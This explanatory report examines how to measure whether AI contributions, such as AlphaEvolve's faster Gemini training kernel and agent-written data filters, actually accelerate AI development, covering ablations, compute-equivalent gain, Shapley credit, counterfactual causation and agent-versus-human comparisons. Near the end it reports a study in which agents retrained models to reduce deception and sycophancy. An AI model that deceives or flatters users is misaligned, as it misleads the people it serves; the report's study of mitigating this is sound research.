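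The link between merging and reviewing is similarly weak in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research and development code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may account for it.

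Unreviewed code that runs in a training job still counts as adopted. But its merge shows only that nobody stopped it, so an investigator needs other evidence to judge whether the code was any good.

### Why gains in small models can disappear in large ones

Since a full-sized test costs too much, researchers have to extrapolate from their small models. A model's avoidable error often falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it, so they can compare two methods across sizes.

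Let C be the training compute, measured as a multiple of the smallest experiment. Suppose the avoidable error is 4 × C^(−0.10) with the old method and 3.6 × C^(−0.09) with the new one. The new method cuts the error by 10% in the smallest experiment, but its advantage falls to 8% with ten times the compute and 6% with a hundred times, because it gains a little less from each increase. The two errors are equal when C^0.01 equals 4/3.6, which is when C is about 38,000, and in larger runs the new method makes the model worse. A team that tested only the smallest size would adopt the new method without seeing its advantage shrink, which tests at three sizes could reveal.

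The filter could help a small model but hurt a frontier model. A small model trains on a small sample of the web, so it still has enough fresh pages after the filter discards some. A frontier model may need nearly every usable page. If the filter discards a third of them, the model may have to train on the remaining pages twice, and the harm from repetition could outweigh the benefit of cleaner data.

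Poor tuning of an old method can make a new one look better when it isn't. The best learning rate, for instance, often changes with model size and training method. If a team searches carefully for settings that suit the new method but leaves the old one with settings chosen for a different model, the new method may perform better only because of its settings.

When agents can run hundreds of experiments, it is especially easy to mistake luck for a real improvement. Suppose an agent tries 400 variations of a filter, none of which has any real effect, and random differences between training runs shift each result by about 1%. The best of the 400 will typically appear about 3% better than no filter. Before accepting that improvement, researchers should repeat the winning experiment with new random starting values, preferably on a larger model.

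Large training runs also have engineering problems that small ones don't. They spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so speeding up the calculation may just leave the chips waiting for the network. Some methods that work smoothly on small models make the training of large ones unstable. Even a dramatic result in small models may therefore not carry over to large ones, as Anthropic found with its agents' work on supervising a stronger model.

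Changes that speed up a calculation without altering its result avoid many of these risks, because the model learns the same things in less time. They still need tests under realistic conditions. For example, *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's system for generating fast chip code, reports that one of the system's programs was at least as fast as the existing version in every configuration tested, and usually 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Such a result makes adoption much safer, but only the records of a training run can show that the run used the code.

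### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The clearest public case of an AI contribution that reached the training of later models comes from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs, and reported that one of its improvements had shortened Gemini's training.

The improvement was to a kernel, a small program that repeatedly carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices (large grids of numbers), which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The matrices are too big for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel splits each multiplication into pieces. The pieces must be small enough to fit, but making them too small wastes time on moving data. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for splitting up the work.

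Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the technical paper on the system, describe the search as a kind of artificial evolution:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that gives any version of the program a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
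3. Gemini models propose edits. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones.
4. The system runs each edited program and scores it, starting with small tests that weed out faulty versions cheaply.
5. The promising versions go into the database, and the cycle begins again.

A language model may propose edits that don't help, so the search relies mainly on the score to filter them out. An edit survives only if the program scores better when it runs. For a kernel, the obvious measure is speed, provided that its answers are right. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption on Google's AI chips, explains that only correct programs with top scores return to the database. The method therefore suits problems that a computer can grade, and Novikov and colleagues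 acknowledge that it can't handle those that need manual experiments.

AlphaEvolve's rules made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The summary *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports the 23% as an average gain over rules designed by human experts. Google DeepMind also says that optimising a kernel this way takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

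The 23% and 1% figures are consistent. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. That would shorten the whole training run by 1% if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the original time, which is plausible for one important operation among many. Converting the 1% saving into days of progress requires a separate calculation.

This evidence goes further than most because Google DeepMind identifies the component, the size of the improvement and its effect on the training of Gemini models. But the figures are the company's own, and the announcement does not specify which version of Gemini was trained with the faster kernel or include records from the run. People chose the kernel as the target and defined success, and the automated search produced the new rules, so the contribution was joint.

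Other results in the same announcement had reached different stages of adoption. AlphaEvolve's improved method for assigning jobs to machines had been running in Google's data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A simplified circuit had been added to the design of a future AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) confirmed that a circuit proposed by the system was part of the silicon of Google's next-generation chips. For another kernel, FlashAttention, the 2025 announcement gives a speed-up of up to 32.5% but doesn't report that this saved time in any training run. The 2026 update describes AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure but gives no new figure for Gemini's training.

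OpenAI has made a similar claim with less detail. In July 2026, it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this contribution is not mentioned in the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the models and their safety tests. Adoption would be far easier to check if system cards routinely listed the AI contributions used in a training run.

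### Ability without adoption

Most reported speed-ups larger than AlphaEvolve's 1% come from tests. In one such test, Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold across successive Claude models. A 52-fold speed-up cuts the program's running time by 98%, while AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

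The test program leaves much room for improvement, while experts had already tuned the code that trains Gemini, so the results don't show that Claude is a far better optimiser than AlphaEvolve. The rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that newer models are better at this kind of engineering, and it makes useful contributions to real training code more likely. But a model could score 52 on the test without anyone using its code to train another model.

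Kirgis and colleagues tested a more open-ended ability. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character. The agents had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

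The agents read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Yet the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the first results were disappointing. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

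Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already settled on their own answers. Conference reviewers want originality and clear writing, but a company would use an unoriginal trick from a poorly written paper if it saved 1% of a training run. The authors did find some minor results interesting. Both agents worked without a research supervisor and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, when an experienced colleague might have told them to run a better test.

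How much these rejections matter for frontier AI depends on what kind of research produces its progress, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most progress comes from improving things a computer can score, such as the speed of a kernel, AlphaEvolve is the more relevant example, and agents can already supply work that companies adopt. If progress depends more on deciding what to test and when to give up on an idea, most of what agents produce alone would fail at the first human review.

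## Measuring what an adopted change did to the later model

A faster kernel, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini, leaves the model's calculations unchanged, so engineers can measure its benefit by timing it. A filter that removes near-identical web pages changes what the model learns, so the company has to run an ablation, in which it trains the model once with the filter and once without it, and compares the two.

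### Training the model twice

The comparison is informative only if the adopted change is the sole difference between the two runs. Both should draw on the same collection of web pages and use the same amount of text and computation, and each needs settings that suit it. They should also start from the same random values, because two runs of an identical recipe end with slightly different scores.

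Researchers usually give both runs the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but the starting values can easily differ anyway. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a component that handles word positions. Building the smaller model used random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 blocks of values present in both models started out different. Removing the component seemed to change the benefit of a certain way of preparing the data by a large −0.69. When the researchers copied the starting values from one model to the other, the estimate became +0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero.

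Reports on new models seldom include a clean ablation. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 73 claims of a new architecture or training feature in a random sample of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only 19 of the claims had a comparison that held model size, data and amount of text fixed. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had none. Four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run, and all four dated from before 2024. Language models did the counting and no human has checked it, so the figures are approximate.

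Much of the reason is that a second full-scale run costs as much as the first. Türkoğlu suspects most teams would rather spend the money on a better model.

An adopted change needs to be tested because promising changes often don't work. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 published modifications to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. They gave every version the same data, computation and training recipe, and repeated the unmodified run with several random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. At 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), only two modifications passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. One of them failed to train stably at 3 billion. The presence of an AI-written change in a successful model is therefore, by itself, weak evidence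 that the change helped.

### What a small run can stand in for

Companies train small models with and without the change, then extrapolate the difference to larger models using scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's error to its training compute. The extrapolation assumes that the curves for the old and new methods keep their shape far beyond the largest test, that researchers tuned both methods equally well at every size, and that error tracks the abilities the company cares about.

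A test of a change can mislead if it relies on small models, poor tuning, or prediction error as a measure of ability. Small tests can hide a benefit as well as exaggerate one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures were almost invisible in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but appeared at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Poor tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. One well-known training algorithm long seemed much worse than its rival for Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Finally, models with similar error at predicting text can differ in ability. With two of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, models came within 2–3% of the unmodified model's error but scored 6 to 16 points lower on practical tasks.

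An extrapolated ablation is still far better than comparing last year's model with this year's, because many other things changed between them. But its result should be reported as a range instead of a single number.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ablations produce results in awkward units. One change adds two points on a mathematics test, another lowers prediction error by 1%, and it is hard to say which matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into training compute. Train a model with compute C and the change, and record its score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the change would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

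CEG = C′ / C

If the filter lets a model trained with 10 units of compute match an unfiltered model trained with 12, its compute-equivalent gain is 1.2.

The figure holds only for the score used to calculate it. Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. So the extra training was not equivalent to 3,900 times GPT-3's training compute in general. More compute tends to improve all of a model's abilities, whereas a particular change may improve only one.

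### How many days is 1% worth?

A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into time by asking how long the field normally takes to achieve the same gain. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year. Then a change is worth

days = 365 × ln(CEG) / ln(g)

A change that cuts training compute by 1% has a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.99, or 1.0101, whose natural logarithm is 0.01005. If efficiency triples every year, the change equals 365 × 0.01005 / 1.099, or a little over 3 days of progress, where 1.099 is the natural logarithm of 3. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it equals about 2 days. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which on the same chips is a 1% cut in compute.

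*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the tripling. It fitted a scaling law to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, amount of training data and error at predicting text from standard collections. An extra term for the year captures how much better a later model does than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The paper's best estimate is that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a 1% saving in compute equals 2 to 6 days of progress.

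This estimate covers only pretraining, and it comes from observing existing models, which differ in many ways besides their methods. Some later estimates are higher and some are lower. Cunningham and colleagues list two for all training methods together, one of 3.5 times a year and one of 10, and sixfold growth is about midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates a doubling every 6 months, midway between the 8-month figure for training and a figure of about 4 months for the cost of running models. The 4-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware. The lowest estimate below comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the historical trend from experiments.

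| Growth in efficiency per year | Where it comes from | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining | 4.9 days |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3.3 days |
| 4-fold | Forethought, training and running models | 2.6 days |
| 6-fold | Midway between the two whole-stack estimates | 2.0 days |
| 10-fold | Higher whole-stack estimate | 1.6 days |

The values fall as growth rises, because a faster field makes up the same 1% sooner. If AI help has raised the growth rate, the choice of row depends on the question. Estimating how long a laboratory without AI would take to make up the loss requires the slower growth rate it would have had.

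A change worth 3 days of progress may not bring the next model's release forward by 3 days, because the company may use the saving for a slightly larger run and release on the planned date. The saving also depends on where the change applies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took most of the rest. A change that speeds up every experiment as well as the final run frees about ten times as much compute as one that works only at full scale.

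A 1% saving can still matter. Tripling efficiency in a year through 1% savings alone would take about 109 of them, and a laboratory whose agents found two a week would have 104. This assumes that each saving still works when all the others are in place.

### Changes that depend on one another

Suppose a team adopts the filter along with a higher learning rate. Repeated pages make training unstable at the higher rate, so raising the rate helps only on filtered data. At the old rate, the filter makes no difference to the score. The team trains a model with each of the four combinations of filter and learning rate and scores each model on a benchmark.

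| | Old learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered data** | 60 | 60 |
| **Filtered data** | 60 | 66 |

The two changes together gain 6 points, and removing either one from the final model loses all 6. These leave-one-out effects add up to 12 points, twice the actual gain. The separate effects of the researcher and the agent also added up to twice the gain when the filter needed both.

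The opposite error is also possible. The second change might be a training rule that makes the network ignore text it has already memorised. If either this rule or the filter alone is enough to raise the score to 66, removing just one leaves the score unchanged. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) describes the same problem for investment strategies, where leave-one-out gives no credit to either of two such features, although together they earned the whole return. A laboratory that tested its agents' contributions one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

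Developers sometimes add the changes one at a time instead, keeping each as they add the next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, starts from a baseline and adds new data, then a new architecture, then new training settings. The gains from the steps always sum to the total gain, but the credit each change gets depends on the order. In the table, whichever change a team added second, the filter or the learning rate, would get credit for all 6 points.

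The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging a change's effect over every possible order. The filter adds 0 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3, and the learning rate's is also 3. The values always sum to the total, which is largely why Moehle and colleagues prefer them. Calculating them exactly requires scoring every combination of changes. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations and thirty have about a billion, so analysts usually score only a sample. For frontier models, even that sample would have to come from small runs.

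Leave-one-out measures what the finished model would lose if one change were missing and everything else stayed the same. If an agent found the filter and a researcher chose the learning rate, the model would score 60 without the agent's contribution, so that contribution made the model 6 points better. The Shapley value of 3 divides credit for the improvement, which is useful for comparing contributors or awarding bonuses, but it does not describe any model the company could have trained.

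To measure the effect of AI contributions as a whole, the company should remove all of them together and see how the model performs, rather than use either figure. If agents had supplied both changes in the version with two redundant changes, this test would find the full 6 points that leave-one-out missed.

Credit is also harder to assign when contributions arrive at different times. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Shapley values to credit programs that solve logic puzzles for progress in their field. An early program can look nearly worthless next to successors that do everything it did, so the report also used a variant, the temporal Shapley value, which accounts for when each program appeared. The same problem arises when a better filter replaces an AI-designed one after a year. Removing the old filter would not make today's model worse, though it may have improved every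 model trained while it was in use.

### Taking apart a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent ablation of historical progress in language models. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then measured how many times as much compute the altered model needed to reach the same error, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. Most gains were modest. A newer way of encoding word positions had a gain of 1.44, a newer activation function (the simple calculation inside each artificial neuron) had a gain of 1.17, and learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range to an earlier point in each layer.

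If changes were independent, their gains would multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates for four Transformer components predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain in efficiency, but a Transformer with all four reverted was only 1.33 times less efficient. For the whole path from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. A likely reason is that the rest of a modern model is suited to the component the experimenter removed, so removing it lowers efficiency by more than adding it originally raised it. The size of the discrepancy is less certain than its direction, because reading the gains from individual training curves instead of fitted ones changes the measured figures from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9.

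Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement in small models, far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. To see whether changes whose benefit grows with scale could explain the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. As compute C increased, the LSTM's avoidable error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's in proportion to C^(−0.093). The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of large models in 2023, its advantage was 352-fold, even with older components and an outdated rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Correcting that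 rule added a factor of 3.7.

In their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the compute of a large 2023 model. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves anchored where the measurements begin, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The finding that two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress holds across this range, and is much more reliable than the estimate of the total.

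Some algorithms help more at larger scale, which undermines the idea of a single rate of algorithmic progress. One example is a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network on each input. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays constant at twofold. The improvement over LSTMs comes from the company buying more chips, which makes an old invention more valuable, and not from any new discovery by humans or AI. An investigator who credits AI with a share of "algorithmic progress" therefore has to state the baseline.

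The historical data alone can't settle how much of the progress was like this. Ho and colleagues tried models in which the benefit of scale itself changed, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. The experiments also omit areas where agents now work. Gundlach and colleagues ablated no datasets, and they tested no innovations from after 2023, when most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning took place. Their results are good evidence about how architectural changes combine, but little evidence about how much a filter for web pages improves a model.

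### A higher score or a better researcher

For an AI contribution to speed up later development, the improved model must be more useful to the people and agents who build its successor. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that customers pay for, and only the narrow ones feed directly back into AI research. A general benchmark average may rise because a chatbot got better at recalling celebrity birthdays, which doesn't improve any experiments, and it could barely move when an agent gets better at noticing faulty experiments, even if that is valuable in the laboratory.

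Small improvements are also hard to detect in any score. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. A 1% saving in compute would therefore raise the index by about 0.065 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in benchmark results. If the company uses the saving to train an equally capable model with less compute, the score doesn't change, and the contribution can help later research only through the compute it frees.

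For larger changes, the natural test is to compare the versions of the model with and without the change as research tools. The company would give both versions to comparable researchers, or run both as agents on the same unsolved training problems with the same budget, and count the improvements that hold up. This costs more than running a benchmark, and the difference may still be too small to detect. But if a change raises benchmark scores and makes no difference in this test, the higher scores are a poor reason to expect faster progress.

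A full-scale ablation compares the agent's filter with no filter. Without the agent, a laboratory might have used an equally good filter written by one of its own researchers, so even a perfect ablation cannot show that nobody else would have found the change.

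## What human researchers would have done anyway

Suppose an agent writes the filter for near-identical web pages in March, and ablations confirm that it improves the company's models. A researcher on the data team had noticed the same problem and would have written an equally good filter by July. Crediting the agent with everything its filter ever saves would include years of benefit that the company would have had from July onwards anyway.

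This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would have produced later. Preemption is a particular risk in AI research because people still choose most of the problems that agents work on, and might have solved those problems themselves.

### Why the simple test of causation fails

The simplest test of causation is counterfactual. One event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically. The filter is a case of preemption. Without the agent, the company would still have had a filter in August, so on the simple test the agent did not cause it to have one, even though the company is running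 the agent's code.

Lewis's original theory could handle some of these cases by tracing a chain of events. Suppose the researcher sees the agent's code in April and drops her own project. By May, that code is the company's only way to have a filter in August. The filter in August depends on the code in May, which depends on the agent's session in March, so the agent counts as a cause.

The chain breaks if the backup keeps going to the end. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* retells the standard example, in which Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window and Suzy's gets there first. Even if someone stops Suzy's rock just before it hits, Billy's still breaks the window. Similarly, the researcher may never hear of the agent's filter and keep working on her own filter until July.

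The philosopher Ned Hall concluded that people use "cause" for two different relations, production and dependence. If Suzy's rock breaks a window that would have broken anyway, her throw produced the break, but the break did not depend on her throw. Commit histories and training records can show that an agent produced an improvement, but they can't show whether AI speeds up development, which is a question about dependence.

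Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, proposed a fix that suits research well. An event counts as a cause if, without it, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Without the agent, the filter would have arrived in July instead of March, so the agent's work counts as a cause.

The repair has a gap as a general theory of causation. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* points out that one can alter such examples so that the effect would come at the same time either way. This happens in research too. If the company starts its next full training run on 1 August, it trains the same model on the same filtered data whether the filter was ready in March or in July. A philosopher may still want to say that the agent's code helped cause that model, but the code didn't make the model arrive any sooner, so zero is the correct measure of its effect on the speed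 of development.

### How much earlier the improvement came

One can measure the agent's effect by adding the benefit of using the filter before people would have built their own to the value of the work they did instead, then subtracting the resources the agent used.

Suppose people would have needed four months on average to build the filter without the agent. The laboratory uses 100 units of compute a month on training, and the filter cuts that by 3%, so it saves 3 units a month, or 12 over the four months. Meanwhile, the researcher who would have built the filter works on something else that saves 8 units. If the agent's experiments used 1 unit, the net saving is 19 units. An analyst who ignored that people would have built the filter anyway, and counted three years of use, would credit the filter alone with saving 108 units.

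The 8 units are the hardest part to estimate. The laboratory would have pursued its best ideas even without the agent, so it spends the freed months on an idea it would otherwise have skipped. Such ideas are usually worth less than the average project. The researcher also spends some of that time checking the agent's work.

The average delay isn't always enough to estimate the agent's effect. Suppose people would have taken one, two, three or ten months to find the filter themselves, all equally likely, and a full training run starts five months after the agent's discovery. People would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the run, so the agent's expected effect on that model is a quarter of the filter's full benefit. Using only the average delay of four months would suggest no effect, because people would have found the filter a month before the run.

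If AI brings every improvement forward by four months, the laboratory gains a four-month lead and then advances at its old pace. For it to move at twice its old pace, its lead must grow by a month every month. A list of AI discoveries that each came a few months early fits either pattern, so the list can't show that progress has accelerated.

Taking easy discoveries early can also leave only harder ones to find. Suppose six easy improvements are available at the start of a year, and researchers can find one easy improvement a month or one hard one every three months. Without agents, they find the six easy ones by the end of June and two hard ones by the end of December, for a total of eight. If agents find all six easy ones in January, the researchers can start on the hard ones at once and find four by the end of December, for a total of ten.

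The agents made six of the ten discoveries, but without them the laboratory would have made only two fewer. Their full effect was somewhat larger, because the laboratory also used most of the easy improvements sooner and found each hard one six months earlier. From February, the laboratory found one improvement every three months, when without agents it would still have been finding one a month. Someone who compared only the spring totals would therefore wrongly conclude that the agents had slowed it down. This assumes that the agents can't find the hard improvements; if they can, the gain keeps growing.

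### How often discoveries have a human backup

If Alexander Graham Bell had never lived, the world would have had a telephone at about the same time. Bell filed his patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a competing design. Similarly, (Roughly) Daily (2025), quoting the writer Brian Potter, reports that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880.

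In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention. They argued, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. By the time the sociologist Robert Merton returned to the subject (Merton 1963), scientists, historians, lawyers and others had been pointing out multiple discoveries for a century and a half. Merton went further than most with his 1961 hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which implies that a discovery made by only one person is the exception and needs explaining.

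If Merton was right, human researchers would have made nearly every AI discovery anyway. But a list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are because, as Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*, the people who compile these lists don't attempt a full survey of ideas. The 148 listed cases could be most of the important inventions of their period or a tiny fraction of them. Modern research on "idea twins", which INSEAD Knowledge describes, compares simultaneous discoveries to learn why one became famous and the other did not. It studies only ideas that have a twin, so it can't show what share of all ideas have one.

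There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people usually stop looking for a discovery once someone else publishes it, and their backup attempts leave no trace. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, left many of his results unpublished, so his work gives a rare view of what happens when others keep looking. Others later made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his, which supports Merton, but this could take decades. Cavendish had found what is now called Ohm's law by about 1781, some 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827. A discovery that others would eventually have made could therefore still come too late for a company's next training run.

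The answer also depends on what counts as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this. Almost any data team would think of removing repeated text from the training data, but perhaps nobody else would have thought of a specific method that is fast enough for billions of pages. Investigators will nearly always find humans who would have made the agent's contribution anyway if they describe it broadly, but never if they describe it in enough detail. A useful description covers any alternative that would have worked about as well.

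Past multiples are therefore weak evidence about a new case, and facts about the case itself usually matter more. One is how long people had already been looking. If a new type of chip arrived last week, the lack of fast code for it is little evidence that people would not have written some soon. When AlphaEvolve improved on kernel rules that experts had designed for Gemini's training, the experts' earlier effort was some evidence that they would not have found the better rules the following month. It also matters whether the laboratory could have got the same result from someone else. A rival laboratory may have the same filter, but the first laboratory gains nothing from it if the rival keeps it secret. The best evidence of what people would have done is dated notes from someone in the same laboratory who was already working on the problem, showing how far she had got.

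### Without which AI?

The delay also depends on what the laboratory would have had instead of the agent. Suppose the agent finished the filter in March, and investigators have somehow worked out when the laboratory would have had it under three alternatives.

| What the laboratory has instead | Filter arrives | Time saved by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | November | 8 months |
| Last year's AI | July | 4 months |
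| More people, hired with the agents' budget | May | 2 months |

All three figures could be correct, because they answer different questions. Someone asking whether AI in general speeds up AI development needs the first. Someone reviewing the safety of a new model needs the second, since the laboratory already had half of the eight-month advantage a year ago. A manager deciding whether to buy more agents or hire more people needs the third.

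"No AI at all" needs further definition. A laboratory that had never had AI would have hired more engineers and built better conventional tools. A laboratory that loses its AI overnight has neither the extra engineers nor the better tools, and its staff may be out of practice at writing code by hand. A week-long outage would therefore make AI look more important than it is over several years. The definition also has to specify whether other laboratories have AI. If rivals keep theirs and publish what they find, the laboratory might read about the filter in June, which it couldn't do if nobody had AI.

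The third alternative depends on whether the company could have hired the researchers with that money. A company can start a thousand more agents in minutes, but a good researcher takes months to recruit and needs chips for her experiments. If suitable people were too scarce to hire, spending the agents' budget on them would have produced very little extra research, so the agents saved more than two months.

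### Agents against 28 researchers

One way to estimate what human researchers would have done is to give them the same problem as the AI. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such a comparison. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to retrain small language models to show less of some unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each of ten behaviours for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, testing them in training runs of about 30 minutes and reading one another's results. A method's score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

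Twenty-eight human researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. Each behaviour had only about four human ideas. If every human idea and agent method had an equal chance of being the best, an agent's method would win 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven behaviours about four times in five. The chances were not really equal, because the agents' methods built on one another, but winning on all seven behaviours is still poor evidence that any single AI idea was better than a human one.

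The results on deception have the same problem. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from long searches, and the researchers' figure averages all their ideas. Anthropic also states that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed about 60% to 70% of the gap.

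The agents' methods also suggest that people could have achieved the same results. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge score novelty on two of the behaviours. The agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The agents mostly worked persistently on methods that people had invented. Any competent team could have done that in time, so the agents changed how soon the work was done and at what cost.

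Chen and colleagues put an AI agent's model use at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A full 48-hour search by five agents would therefore cost $960, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, although the agents also needed far more time on chips. For work that a computer can score quickly, a laboratory that spent the same budget on people would thus progress much more slowly than one that used agents.

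Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed human direction by starting 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them. The two sets performed about equally well, so the agents did not need these researchers' ideas for this task. They still depended on human knowledge, because all the runs drew on the same published literature, and people had chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks.

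In Anthropic's earlier study of weak models supervising stronger ones, two human researchers spent seven days refining their methods and were still far behind the agents at the end. They would therefore have needed more than a week to catch up, but we can't tell how much more, or whether they ever would have. A better design would give people the same chips and feedback as the agents and measure how long they took to match the agents' result.

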